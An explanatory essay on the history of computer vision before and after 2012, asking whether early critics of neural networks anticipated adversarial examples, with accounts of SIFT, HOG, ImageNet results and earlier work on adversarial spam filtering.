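# Did Computer Vision's Early Critics of Neural Networks Foresee Adversarial Examples?

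## How did computers recognize images before 2012, and what changed that year?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images. One of its basic tasks is classification, which means naming the object in a photograph. For most of the 2000s, the best classification programs relied on *hand-designed features*, measurements of an image that people chose in advance, such as how many edges run in each direction. Neural networks, which learn their measurements from examples, had a small following, and most vision researchers doubted that they were a sound basis for the field. In 2012, a neural network won the field's main contest by a wide margin.

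In December 2013 researchers showed that they could take a photograph that such a network classified correctly, change it by an amount too small to see, and make the network misclassify it. An input altered on purpose in this way is called an *adversarial example*, and the change is called a *perturbation*. The skeptics had spent years calling neural networks opaque and unreliable. Whether they foresaw this weakness depends on what they actually predicted, and on whether the hand-designed systems they preferred, which have a lot in common with neural networks, would have resisted such changes any better.

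### A photograph in a hand-designed system

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three in color. Comparing these numbers directly can't reliably show that two photographs both contain a bicycle, because moving the camera even slightly changes nearly all of them. Hand-designed systems therefore started by converting the pixels into measurements that change less.

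Nearly every strong system of the period used SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which Lowe (2004) described in full in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. SIFT first picks which points to measure. It blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts neighboring blurred copies from each other, and searches the results for points whose values are higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbors (eight at the same level of blur, nine at the level above, and nine at the level below). It then discards points with low contrast and points along an edge, where the exact position is hard to determine. The remaining points are called *keypoints*, and a picture the size of the bicycle photograph typically has about 2,000.

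Next the program describes the area around each keypoint. It finds the dominant edge direction and measures everything relative to it, so a tilted bicycle gives much the same numbers as an upright one. It lays a 4 × 4 grid over the area and, in each cell, adds up the strength of the edges in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It then treats these numbers as a vector and scales it to a standard length, which cancels changes in contrast. Finally, it reduces any value above 0.2 to 0.2 and scales the vector again.

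None of this involves training. Lowe chose the grid, the number of directions and the 0.2 cutoff by trying alternatives on test images and keeping what worked best. When he added random noise that shifted each pixel's brightness by up to 10% of the full range, the program still got the orientation right for 95% of the keypoints it found again. He warned that candidate points lying close together "are quite unstable to small perturbations of the image", but he had ordinary disturbances in mind, not deliberate tampering.

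HOG, or histograms of oriented gradients, is a similar method that doesn't use keypoints. It divides the whole window into a regular grid of cells, counts the edge directions in each, and evens out the contrast within overlapping blocks of cells. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* tested HOG on finding people in photographs. HOG clearly outperformed the earlier feature sets and separated pedestrians from background almost perfectly on one older database.

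The bicycle photograph is now about 2,000 lists of 128 numbers. Another photograph might have 900 lists, or 3,000, but a classifier needs inputs of a fixed length. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues borrowed a method from text analysis, which can sort documents by counting words and ignoring their order. They collected about 640,000 SIFT descriptions from 1,776 photographs and grouped similar ones into about 1,000 clusters using k-means, a standard clustering method. Each cluster acts as a "visual word". Every patch in a new photograph counts toward the word it most resembles, so the photograph becomes a list of 1,000 counts. This representation, called a *bag of visual words*, doesn't record where in the picture each patch was.

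People did not choose the visual words and could not always interpret them. Csurka and colleagues noted that a word need not correspond to anything like an eye or a car wheel. Even so, their system used a very simple classifier and correctly identified 73% of bicycles among seven categories. Its most common mistake was to call a bicycle a phone.

Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, described this kind of grouping as the most common way to encode patches. By 2012, though, the top contest systems used a more detailed version. Perronnin and Dance, in *Fisher Kernels on Visual Vocabularies for Image Categorization*, replaced the clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds that together approximate where patch descriptions usually fall. A *Fisher vector* records how the patches in one photograph differ, on average,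 from the center and spread of each cloud, while a bag of words records only how many patches landed near each center. The extra detail makes Fisher vectors very long, but *Compressed Fisher Vectors for Large-Scale Image Classification* reported excellent results from them even with the classifiers that need the least computation.

The usual cheap classifier was a linear support vector machine, or linear SVM. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

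score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the features of the photograph, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means "bicycle" and a negative one means "not a bicycle". During training the program picks the weights that separate the two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. With many categories, it trains one classifier for each and chooses the category whose classifier gives the highest score.

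People designed the features, a clustering program found the vocabulary without labels, and only the weights in the last step were learned from labeled examples.

### The same photograph in a convolutional network

A convolutional network also starts with filters, which are small grids of weights, perhaps 11 pixels on a side. The program slides each filter across the bicycle photograph, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. One filter might respond strongly to vertical edges and another to a patch of red. The sums for each filter form a map of where its pattern occurs in the photograph.

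Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights a network needs. LeCun, one of the inventors of these networks, calculated the savings for a 200 × 200 image in his talk *Deep Learning & Convolutional Networks In Vision* (2013). Connecting every pixel to each of 400,000 units takes 16 billion weights, while ten shared filters of 10 × 10 pixels produce the same number of units with only 1,000 weights.

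After filtering, the network applies a non-linear step, usually setting negative responses to zero. It then pools the responses, keeping only the largest (or the average) in each small neighborhood, so the result changes little if a wheel moves a few pixels. The pooled maps become the input for another round of filters, which can respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. After several rounds, the final layers turn the results into one score per category.

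The design is old. In a short history in Communications of the ACM, the vision researcher Jitendra Malik traced the design from studies of the cat's visual cortex to a layered model by Kunihiko Fukushima, and then to work by Yann LeCun and colleagues, who trained every layer of such a network from labeled examples.

LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet pointed out in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* that SIFT and HOG are banks of edge filters followed by a non-linear step and pooling. In a 2013 talk, *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, LeCun wrote on one slide that the mainstream pipeline of 2006–2012 "is not very different from ConvNets". He had an obvious interest in making his approach look like the natural next step, but the comparison holds for each stage, from filtering to pooling to classifying.

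| Step | Hand-designed system | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Edge detectors that people specified | Filters learned from labeled images |
| Non-linear step | Keep the strongest edge direction | Set negative responses to zero |
| Pool | Count edges within each cell | Keep the largest or average response nearby |
| Second round | Visual words or Gaussian clouds, learned without labels, then pooled over the image | More filters and pooling, again learned from labels |
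| Classify | Linear SVM, learned from labels | Final layers, learned from labels |

An experiment by LeCun and colleagues suggests how much the shared arrangement contributes to accuracy on its own. They trained a two-stage network on Caltech-101, a set of 101 object categories, with 30 training photographs for each. Their best version got 65.5% right, about the same as a popular system that combined SIFT with an SVM. When they used random filters instead and trained only the classifier on top, the network got 62.9%. The non-linear steps mattered more than training the filters. With a simpler non-linear step and no contrast normalization, the random version fell to 8.8%. On a dataset this small, learning the filters added less than three percentage points. The 2012 contest, by comparison, supplied about 1.2 million training images.

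### Gradients, and the size of a change

A network learns its filters by adjusting millions of weights. Training runs a labeled photograph through the network, compares the scores with the right answer, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together, these rates give the direction in which the error climbs fastest, so training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with more photographs. *Back-propagation* computes the gradient efficiently by starting from the error and working back through the network one layer at a time.

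The same calculation works on the photograph's pixels. With the weights held fixed, it measures how fast the error would rise if a given pixel got slightly brighter. As LeCun's slides show, back-propagation already passes a gradient from each layer to the layer before it, so continuing to the pixels takes little extra computation. The result shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the error fastest, and much of the later work on adversarial examples depends on it.

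For a linear SVM the gradient of the score with respect to the features needs no calculation at all: it is just the list of weights. Following it back to the pixels is harder. In a bag of visual words, each patch belongs entirely to one word, so a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves every count exactly as it was. The slope is then zero, which gives no hint about which way to go. (Vision researchers also use "gradient" for the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, and that is the sense in the name HOG.)

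Comparing perturbations also requires a measure of their size, and there are three common ones. Put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

- The *largest change* is the most that any single pixel value moves. Mathematicians call it the L∞ norm.
- The *root-mean-square change*, or RMS, is a kind of average: square the change at each pixel, take the mean of the squares, then take the square root. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of values gives the L2 norm.
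- The *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, or PSNR, restates the RMS in decibels. On this scale it equals 20 × log₁₀(1/RMS). A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving the RMS adds about 6 decibels.

In one of his noise tests, Lowe added a random number between −0.01 and 0.01 to every pixel. The largest change is 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. The RMS is 0.01/√3, or roughly 0.0058, and the PSNR is about 45 decibels. Turning a single black pixel white in a 500 × 500 grayscale picture makes the largest change 1, a hundred times bigger, yet the RMS is only 0.002 and the PSNR is 54 decibels. This change is much larger than the noise by the first measure but smaller by the other two, so calling a change "tiny" means little until the measure is stated.

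### The 2012 contest

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010. Entrants trained their programs on labeled photographs from the organizers, then used them to label new photographs whose answers the organizers withheld. There were 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, so the contest measured accuracy on everyday pictures, not on pictures designed to cause mistakes.

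Hand-designed systems won the first two years of the ImageNet challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organizers' account, reports winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, under the name SuperVision. It took raw color pixels as input and had five convolutional layers, three further layers and 60 million learned parameters. Training took about a week on two graphics processors.

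These are the best 2012 results of the leading teams, from the official list that ImageNet published:

| Team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training images | Convolutional network | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, supplied images only | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | SIFT and other features, Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| Oxford VGG | SIFT and color features, Fisher vectors, linear SVMs | 27.0% |
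| XRCE/INRIA | SIFT and color features, Fisher vectors, linear SVMs | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | Color descriptors, SVMs | 29.6% |

Sources give two figures for the winner because the team submitted entries of both kinds. The 16.4% figure is better for comparing designs, and it puts the network almost ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. The leading teams using hand-designed methods were all within three and a half points of each other, and none improved on the previous year's winning score, though this comparison is rough because the organizers changed some categories between years. Oxford called its method a "conventional pipeline", and it was nearly the same as the one described above for the bicycle photograph. The main differences were that Oxford measured SIFT densely across the image instead of only at keypoints, and that each of its two Fisher vectors contained about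 135,000 numbers.

The architecture was only one reason for the success. Malik also pointed to the supply of labeled images and to graphics processors, which the video game industry had paid to develop. The other teams had the same images, but their systems gained much less from them.

By 2013, the vast majority of entries in the contest used convolutional networks, and the winner's error rate had fallen to 11.7%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports an error rate of 2.25% for the 2017 winner, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

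## What did vision researchers hold against neural networks?

Alex Krizhevsky presented the winning network in October 2012 at a European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) workshop in Florence. Many in the audience had avoided neural networks for years. Their reasons are hard to document because researchers rarely write papers about methods they consider dead ends.

Much of the written evidence from before 2013 therefore comes from people who built neural networks and resented how their colleagues treated them. The skeptics' own explanations mostly date from 2017 to 2020, when they knew that neural networks had succeeded and that tiny perturbations could fool them. Supporters had a motive to make the objections sound foolish, and the skeptics had had years to revise their memories. Still, the two groups agree fairly well on what the complaints were.

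### Complaints on record before 2013

In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote that neural networks had "fallen out of favor" over the previous five years. They reported that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had said a paper was less likely to be accepted if its title contained "neural networks" and more likely if it contained "support vector machines".

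Neural networks did work on some tasks. Egmont-Petersen, De Ridder and Handels reviewed more than 200 applications in *Image processing with neural networks*. Simard and his coauthors got an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which was the best result they knew of. But the best SVM in their comparison had an error rate of 0.6%, so the network got only about 20 more of the 10,000 test digits right. And these were images of single digits, 28 pixels on a side, which are much simpler than photographs of objects such as bicycles.

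Simard and colleagues blamed the slowdown in research on a belief that training a network took "arcane black magic". They thought engineers avoided convolutional networks in particular because the code was hard to write. They also mentioned that a network with a bug in its code can still learn and sometimes gives reasonable results, so someone who got a mediocre score couldn't easily tell whether the method was weak or the program was wrong. Their remedy was to change the inputs and weights by tiny amounts and check the resulting change in output against the gradient from back-propagation. They also dropped most of the customary tricks and reported that they didn't need them.

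Another objection was mathematical. Training a linear SVM is a *convex* problem. If f is the error and u and v are any two settings of the weights, then for every t between 0 and 1

f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v)

In words, a straight line between two points on the error surface never passes below the surface. Such a surface has no separate valleys, so a program that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest possible error. A network's error surface does have separate valleys, and training can end in a *local minimum*, a point lower than its surroundings but higher than the bottom of the deepest valley. Nobody could guarantee that training would reach a valley with low error.

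LeCun thought that his colleagues cared far too much about convexity. In a talk titled *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007), he diagnosed the NIPS community with "an acute convexivitis epidemic". He complained that people treated convexity as a virtue in any new model, and often accepted enormous models to get it, or training times that grew as the square or cube of the size of the problem. His slides for *Supervised Deep Learning, The Convolutional Network Architecture* (2009) list the standard worries, including flat spots and saddle points (places that slope up in some directions and down in others). One line about large networks reads "it will be horrible!", followed by "not really, actually" in parentheses. He was making fun of the worry, but the joke depended on his audience recognizing it. His target in 2007, though, was the machine learning community, not vision researchers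 specifically.

The guarantee also covered only the classifier at the end of the hand-designed pipeline, which was less than critics implied. The k-means algorithm that builds a vocabulary of visual words can stop in a local minimum too, so different starting points can give different vocabularies.

Vision researchers also worried about *overfitting*, which means learning the accidents of the training examples along with the real pattern. With a fixed number of examples, making a classifier more flexible at first lowers its error on new cases, but past some point the error rises again because the classifier has enough freedom to fit the noise. Pattern recognition researchers of the 1990s called this effect "peaking" or "the curse of dimensionality", among other names. A hard problem could need hundreds of thousands of examples, and Caltech-101 has only about 9,000 images. Even on ImageNet,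 AlexNet had about 50 parameters for every training image, so by the standards of the time it was reasonable to expect overfitting.

Simard and his coauthors dealt with overfitting by creating more training data. They warped each digit with smooth random distortions meant to imitate the wobble of a human hand. This cut the error of a two-layer network without convolution from 1.6% to 0.7%.

Even people who worked on neural networks conceded that they were opaque. In *Extracting Knowledge from Neural Networks in Image Processing*, Van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg (2003) wrote that the "one major disadvantage" of neural networks was that nobody could comprehensively explain how a trained network reaches its output. They said people saw networks as a "magic tool" or, even more, as a mysterious "black box".

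The closest thing to a record of vision reviewers' views is a letter LeCun wrote in 2012, some months before the contest, withdrawing a paper from CVPR, the field's leading conference. The paper described a convolutional network that works from raw pixels and helps to label every pixel of a scene with the object it belongs to. According to LeCun, the method beat the published results on three standard datasets, and the reviewers counted it as a flaw that the system learned all its features. The paper came out the same year at ICML, a machine learning conference. This evidence is second-hand, since the letter circulates as a repost and gives an angry author's version of what the reviewers meant. If LeCun described the reviews fairly, some reviewers objected to learned features as such, even when the method performed well.

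### Complaints recalled after the outcome was known

Malik's account, from 2017, is the most useful of the later ones because he was a leading vision researcher and is frank about having been wrong: "I was one of those skeptics". He says the main complaint was about results. The mainstream didn't believe that networks could compete with hand-designed features, and it regarded MNIST and CIFAR, a similar collection of tiny pictures, as "toy datasets". Malik remembers telling Hinton that to convince vision researchers he would need results on the real-world datasets they used. That was a fair demand, and Hinton's team met it. But Malik's account is slightly at odds with LeCun's letter, in which good results on the field's own datasets weren't enough.

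Malik writes that the result impressed everyone at the Florence workshop, but that people argued about how far it would generalize. Some doubted that a network good at naming whole images would be any use for object detection, which also requires locating each object. Others brought up local minima again. Some asked whether the finding was "a very fragile one" or one "that other groups would be able to replicate". By "fragile" they meant that other laboratories might not be able to reproduce the result, so they weren't anticipating the work on tampered photographs that came out a year later.

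Malik says that within a year or two, students and company engineers were getting reproducible results in many settings, and a modified version of the same network led the field in object detection. He now considers the fears of overfitting "overblown". But as of 2017 there was still no convincing proof that the training procedure was robust to local minima, and researchers had decided to carry on without one.

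*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a French history of neural networks, opens with a livelier description of the workshop by an anonymous vision researcher interviewed in March 2018. The researcher described a packed room in which the great names of computer vision said that this couldn't be possible and that it wouldn't work for object recognition. Someone asked whether the models were invariant if the image moved, meaning whether their answer would stay the same. According to the interviewee, Krizhevsky didn't even understand the question, and LeCun got up from the back of the room to answer it. LeCun's paper on the subject, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2012), appears in the proceedings of that year's ECCV workshops. Fei-Fei Li, whose group built ImageNet, then asked whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones LeCun had invented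 in the 1980s, and LeCun was delighted to say that they were exactly the same.

The interviewee tells the story for effect, and his numbers are off. He gives the network 100 million parameters when it had 60 million, and puts the best rival's error at 27.03% when the official list has 26.2%. The dialogue is probably inexact too. The mood he describes is more believable, and so is his explanation of it. He says these people thought you had to understand a system and be able to say why each part was there. Then a student beat them all with a big black box, which in his view threw away ten years of intelligence and tuning.

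Roy Davies, a veteran of the field, gave Computer Vision News (2018) a similar explanation. He said people had dropped the networks of the 1990s because "they weren't reliable" and nobody knew how they worked. He disliked the deep networks of the 2010s because nobody knew how they worked either, though he admitted that they worked extremely well. He doesn't say what he meant by "reliable". He could have meant that training often failed, or that trained networks made unpredictable mistakes. The difference matters for judging whether he and his colleagues had noticed anything like adversarial examples.

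Pascal Fua, a computer vision researcher at EPFL, recalled in CVPR Daily (2020) being told at the start of a PhD that neural networks "did not work and that I should not touch them". Fua followed the advice "and, as result, knew very little about them". Presumably, some other students also picked up their skepticism from their elders and never had a reason to test it.

### Warnings about the field's own systems

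Vision researchers did publish experiments on brittle recognition before 2013, and good ones. The systems that failed in them were hand-designed.

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, suspected that the standard tests were too easy, so they tried them on a simple program that ought to fail. The program imitates V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process what the eyes see, and does little more than detect edges. It runs 96 fixed filters over the image, covering 16 orientations and six scales of detail. It then evens out the responses locally, limits them to between 0 and 1, and passes the result to a linear classifier. This is roughly one layer of a convolutional network with hand-set filters. It has no special mechanism for coping when an object moves, turns or changes size.

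On Caltech-101 this deliberately crude program got 61% right with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30. These scores matched or beat the published results of five leading systems from 2006, which ranged from matching sets of local features to models based on the visual cortex. None of the five was a convolutional network trained by back-propagation. A linear SVM working on raw pixels got only about 17%, so the edge filters did improve accuracy, though not by recognizing objects in any ordinary sense.

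Pinto and colleagues then tested the program on what should have been a far easier task, telling cars from planes. They rendered the pictures from 3-D models to control exactly how much the position, size and angle of each object varied. The program did well with little variation, but its accuracy fell as the variation increased, eventually to 50%, the same as guessing. Training on 1,530 images per category instead of 100 barely helped, adding 2.7 percentage points at one of the levels of variation they tried.

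They concluded that Caltech-101 was a bad test because photographers had chosen how to frame most of its pictures, and the backgrounds tended to go with the categories. A program could therefore score well by using regularities that had little to do with the object. The cars-and-planes experiment is weaker evidence about the five published systems, because only the V1 program was tested that way. The others might have done better, but nobody could tell from their Caltech-101 scores.

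Three years later, Torralba and Efros (2011) criticized the datasets directly in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They began with a game in which players looked at a few images and guessed which of twelve well-known datasets they came from. Most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right. A linear SVM got 39%, compared with 8% for random guessing. If the datasets had all been fair samples of the visual world, the game would have been nearly impossible.

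For the main experiment they took six datasets that all contained cars and people. They trained a classifier on one dataset, tested it on all six, and repeated this for each of the others. They used the most standard methods available: a bag of visual words with a non-linear SVM to decide whether an image contained the object, and HOG with a linear SVM to find where it was. Their score, average precision, is high when a program ranks the true cars above everything else. It runs from 0 to 100, and random guessing would get about 5 on the whole-image task. The averages over the six datasets were:

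| Task | Method | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a car? | Visual words, SVM | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| Where is the car? | HOG, linear SVM | 72.4 | 44.8 |
| Is there a person? | Visual words, SVM | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| Where is the person? | HOG, linear SVM | 71.1 | 45.6 |

Results varied widely around these averages. A car classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on that dataset and 26.7 on others, while one trained on PASCAL VOC, the field's main contest before ImageNet, fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. In deciding whether an image contained a person, the classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet did better on other datasets than on their own, because some of the others were so easy. Even so, Torralba and Efros pointed out that a drop as large as the average for cars would take a method from first place in the PASCAL competition to near the bottom.

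Torralba and Efros found several sources of bias in image datasets. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, and ImageNet included many racing cars. Image searches for "mug" returned mugs with the handle on the right. The pictures without the object mattered too. If every boat in the training set is on water and few of the other pictures show water, a classifier can learn to detect water instead of boats. Torralba and Efros considered that the recognition methods might be terrible and might be learning the quirks of each dataset. But they didn't want to blame the methods alone, because no reasonable program would recognize the side of a family sedan if the only cars in its training data were racing cars seen from behind.

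They commented on neural networks only once, in an aside about face detection, where a network had been central to the first breakthrough in the 1990s. They gave more of the credit to the training data and noted that very different techniques had since done about as well.

### What the complaints predicted about an accurate network

Suppose a network trains successfully, it's accurate on photographs outside its training set, and other groups can build it too. Most of the complaints offer no basis for predicting anything else about it. People who expected weak results on real datasets were expecting that no such network would exist, and so were those who worried about replication.

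Local minima can leave a network with a high error, or make its quality depend on its starting weights. Worrying about them gave no reason to expect other failures once the measured error was low. Even a guarantee of finding the best weights wouldn't have protected a network against altered photographs. Convexity provides that guarantee for a linear SVM, but it only describes how the error changes when the weights change and the photographs stay fixed. An adversarial example changes the photograph instead, so even a linear SVM with the best possible weights has no guarantee against it.

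An overfitted classifier does worse on new images than on its training images. The ImageNet organizers withheld the answers to the test images, so a low error on them is direct evidence against ordinary overfitting. A classifier could still overfit in the way Torralba and Efros measured, with high accuracy on new pictures from the same source and much lower accuracy on pictures from a different one. This kind of overfitting does predict errors by an accurate system, whether it is a network or designed by hand. But those errors occur on photographs that look different from the training set, whereas an adversarial example looks just like a photograph that the network already gets right.

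The question about moving images comes closer to foreseeing adversarial examples, because it's the only complaint in these sources about whether a working network would still give the same answer after a specific change to the input. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo had asked much the same about their own V1 program and found that it wouldn't. But moving or turning an object is an everyday change that people can usually see, and it alters many pixel values at once. Nobody in the room is on record as asking about a change too small to see, or about one chosen because it would cause a mistake.

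The last objection, opacity, is the hardest to score. If nobody knows how a network reaches its answers, nobody can say in advance which inputs will make it fail, and it may well fail in surprising ways. Adversarial examples fit that description, but so would almost any other failure, and the objection would be consistent even with a network that never failed. Critics who complained about black boxes gave a reason to distrust a network with a good test score, but they didn't say what would go wrong with it.

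## Who came closest to describing the problem before 2012?

Some researchers who were not among the skeptics had studied how trained classifiers respond to altered or meaningless input. A few of them built neural networks, and others worked on spam filters, which spammers are always trying to fool.

Earlier work had some, but never all, of the four parts of the 2013 discovery that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described. First, the fooled models were accurate and included the best neural networks of the time. Second, on ImageNet photographs, people couldn't see the changes that fooled the models. Third, a deliberate search reliably found such changes. Fourth, the same altered image often fooled other models, even ones with a different design or different training images.

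### Neural network researchers

In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) described how to run a trained network backwards. The user chooses an output, such as "3" for a program that reads digits, and the method looks for an input that produces it. It starts from some input x and measures how far the network's outputs oₖ are from the desired values tₖ:

E(x) = Σₖ (oₖ(x) − tₖ)²

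The program then takes small steps downhill, as in training, but it changes the input instead of the weights. It stops when the output is close enough to the target. With η as the step size, each step is

x ← x − η ∂E/∂x

Williams had introduced much the same procedure earlier, and Linden and Kindermann rediscovered it. They found that the result depends on the starting point, so it isn't unique, and recommended inversion as a tool for examining networks.

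This is most of what an adversarial attack needs, but nothing keeps the result close to the starting image. Someone could have started with a 7 that the network read correctly, adjusted the image to make the network output a 3, and stopped as soon as the network misread it. The result would probably still have looked like a 7, though perhaps a noisy one. Goodfellow and colleagues later changed pixels in small images of digits by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which people can easily see.

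Bromley and Denker (1993) worked on how digit-recognition programs handle input that isn't a digit. A program with ten categories must choose one of them unless it can reject the image. Their solution, described in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, was to include non-digit images in the training. An adversarial example is nearly the opposite case, because the image is perfectly readable and the program should read it correctly rather than reject it.

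The clearest statement of the problem from within neural network research came from Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun, who then spelled his name Le Cun. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wrote in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* that small changes to an input should not change the output. They tried to enforce this by adding a penalty to the error that training minimizes. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models* (2017) gives the formula as

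L′ = L + λ ‖∂L/∂x‖²

where L is the ordinary error, ∂L/∂x is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a small perturbation r, the error changes by roughly (∂L/∂x) · r, and this product can never exceed ‖∂L/∂x‖ × ‖r‖. If the gradient at an image is small, then no tiny change to that image can raise the error much, whichever pixels it affects. The guarantee is only approximate, because the gradient itself changes as the image does.

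In 1992 LeCun was already penalizing the quantity that attackers would later exploit, but he and Drucker wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), they reported that the penalty did improve accuracy on new characters. Such a test uses other people's ordinary handwriting, so a network can pass it and still be easy to fool with characters altered to cause a mistake. The penalty doesn't seem to have been enough to prevent this. Goodfellow (2016) listed it, under the name double backpropagation, among failed defenses in the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, though the slide gives no figures.

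### Spam filters

Spammers had a financial reason to look for a classifier's mistakes. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary who is penalized for every change to a message.

Their filter used naive Bayes, a standard method that weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total is too high. This is a linear classifier, like the SVM in a hand-designed vision system, but it learns its weights by counting how often words appear in each kind of mail.

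In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. Each added word loses the spammer 1 point and getting a message through gains 20, so the spammer will add up to 20 words. It is best to start with the words that the filter most strongly associates with legitimate mail. If some changes lose more points than others, finding the combination that gets the message through for the fewest points is much harder, and Dalvi and colleagues gave an approximate method for it. If that combination would lose more points than success gains, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

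Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. They also built a filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy, and it missed 93 and 164 messages in the same two tests. However, they assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew every weight in the original filter.

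Real spammers rarely know that much. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed only that the spammer could send test messages and see which ones got through. They wrote the cost of an altered message x as

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would like to send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. With a cost like this, a researcher can ask for the smallest change that fools a model, which is also the natural question to ask about a photograph.

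But the answer depends on how changes are penalized. If the features can take any value, this formula gives the lowest total penalty when the entire change goes into the feature with the most weight relative to its penalty, which produces one big, conspicuous change. If the penalty depended only on the largest change to any feature, changing every feature by a tiny amount would be better. In a photograph, that is much harder to see.

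Words are either present or absent, so for email Lowd and Meek used a different method. It starts from a legitimate message that gets through and makes it more and more like the spam, keeping each change only if the filter still accepts the result. They proved that the attack never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. They tried it on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack changed 23 words to get past the naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a *maximum entropy* filter, which learns its weights by trying to separate the two kinds of mail. The median attack took more than 100,000 test messages against each filter. These figures leave out the runs that never got started, about a sixth of those against naive Bayes and more than a quarter of those against maximum entropy.

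A companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, reports that the more accurate of two filters was easier to fool, a result the vision skeptics would have found useful. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the naive Bayes filter at the same rate of false alarms. But with enough test messages, an attacker could find nine words that would get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter gave some words much larger weights, so an attacker who found those words needed fewer of them.

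Lowd and Meek also tried attacking without any access to the filters. They looked for words that were common in public collections of text but rare in an archive of spam. Here is their estimate of how many such words would get half the blocked spam through:

| Source of words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
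| USENET discussions | 257 | 149 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, since many spammers were already using them. The chosen words worked against both filters, but the best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other. Lowd and Meek noted that they ranked words much as naive Bayes computes its weights. In effect, the attacker was building a rough copy of one filter from public data, and the words it picked also worked on a filter trained by a different method. This is close to transfer, although Lowd and Meek didn't design an attack against one filter and then test it on the other.

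They even tried a forerunner of adversarial training. Their strongest attack made the maximum entropy filter catch 99.94% less spam. After they retrained the filter on altered messages, the loss was only 0.15%. They assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain it faster than spammers could find new words.

In *Wild Patterns*, their review of the field's history, security researchers Biggio and Roli call these altered emails the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They want their own field to get credit for work done before 2013, but the label is fair because spammers alter messages on purpose to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The big difference is that anyone reading the email can see the extra words, which the spammer doesn't mind as long as the sales pitch is still readable.

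Spammers attacked image-reading software too. Around 2005, they began putting their text inside attached pictures. Once filters could read that text, spammers added random noise patterns to the pictures to block the filters. Those patterns were also easy to see.

### The tank that wasn't there

The best-known warning about neural networks is a story about tanks. In the version that Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) told in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, the army trained an early network to spot tanks partly hidden in the woods. The network did well, even on photographs it hadn't trained on, but it failed completely on new pictures the researchers took in the same woods. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell the weather apart instead of detecting tanks.

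Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the tank story a "legend", and they were probably right. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects dozens of tellings and finds no original report. The tellings differ on the decade, the army and which pictures were sunny, and in some the clue is the time of day or how the film was developed.

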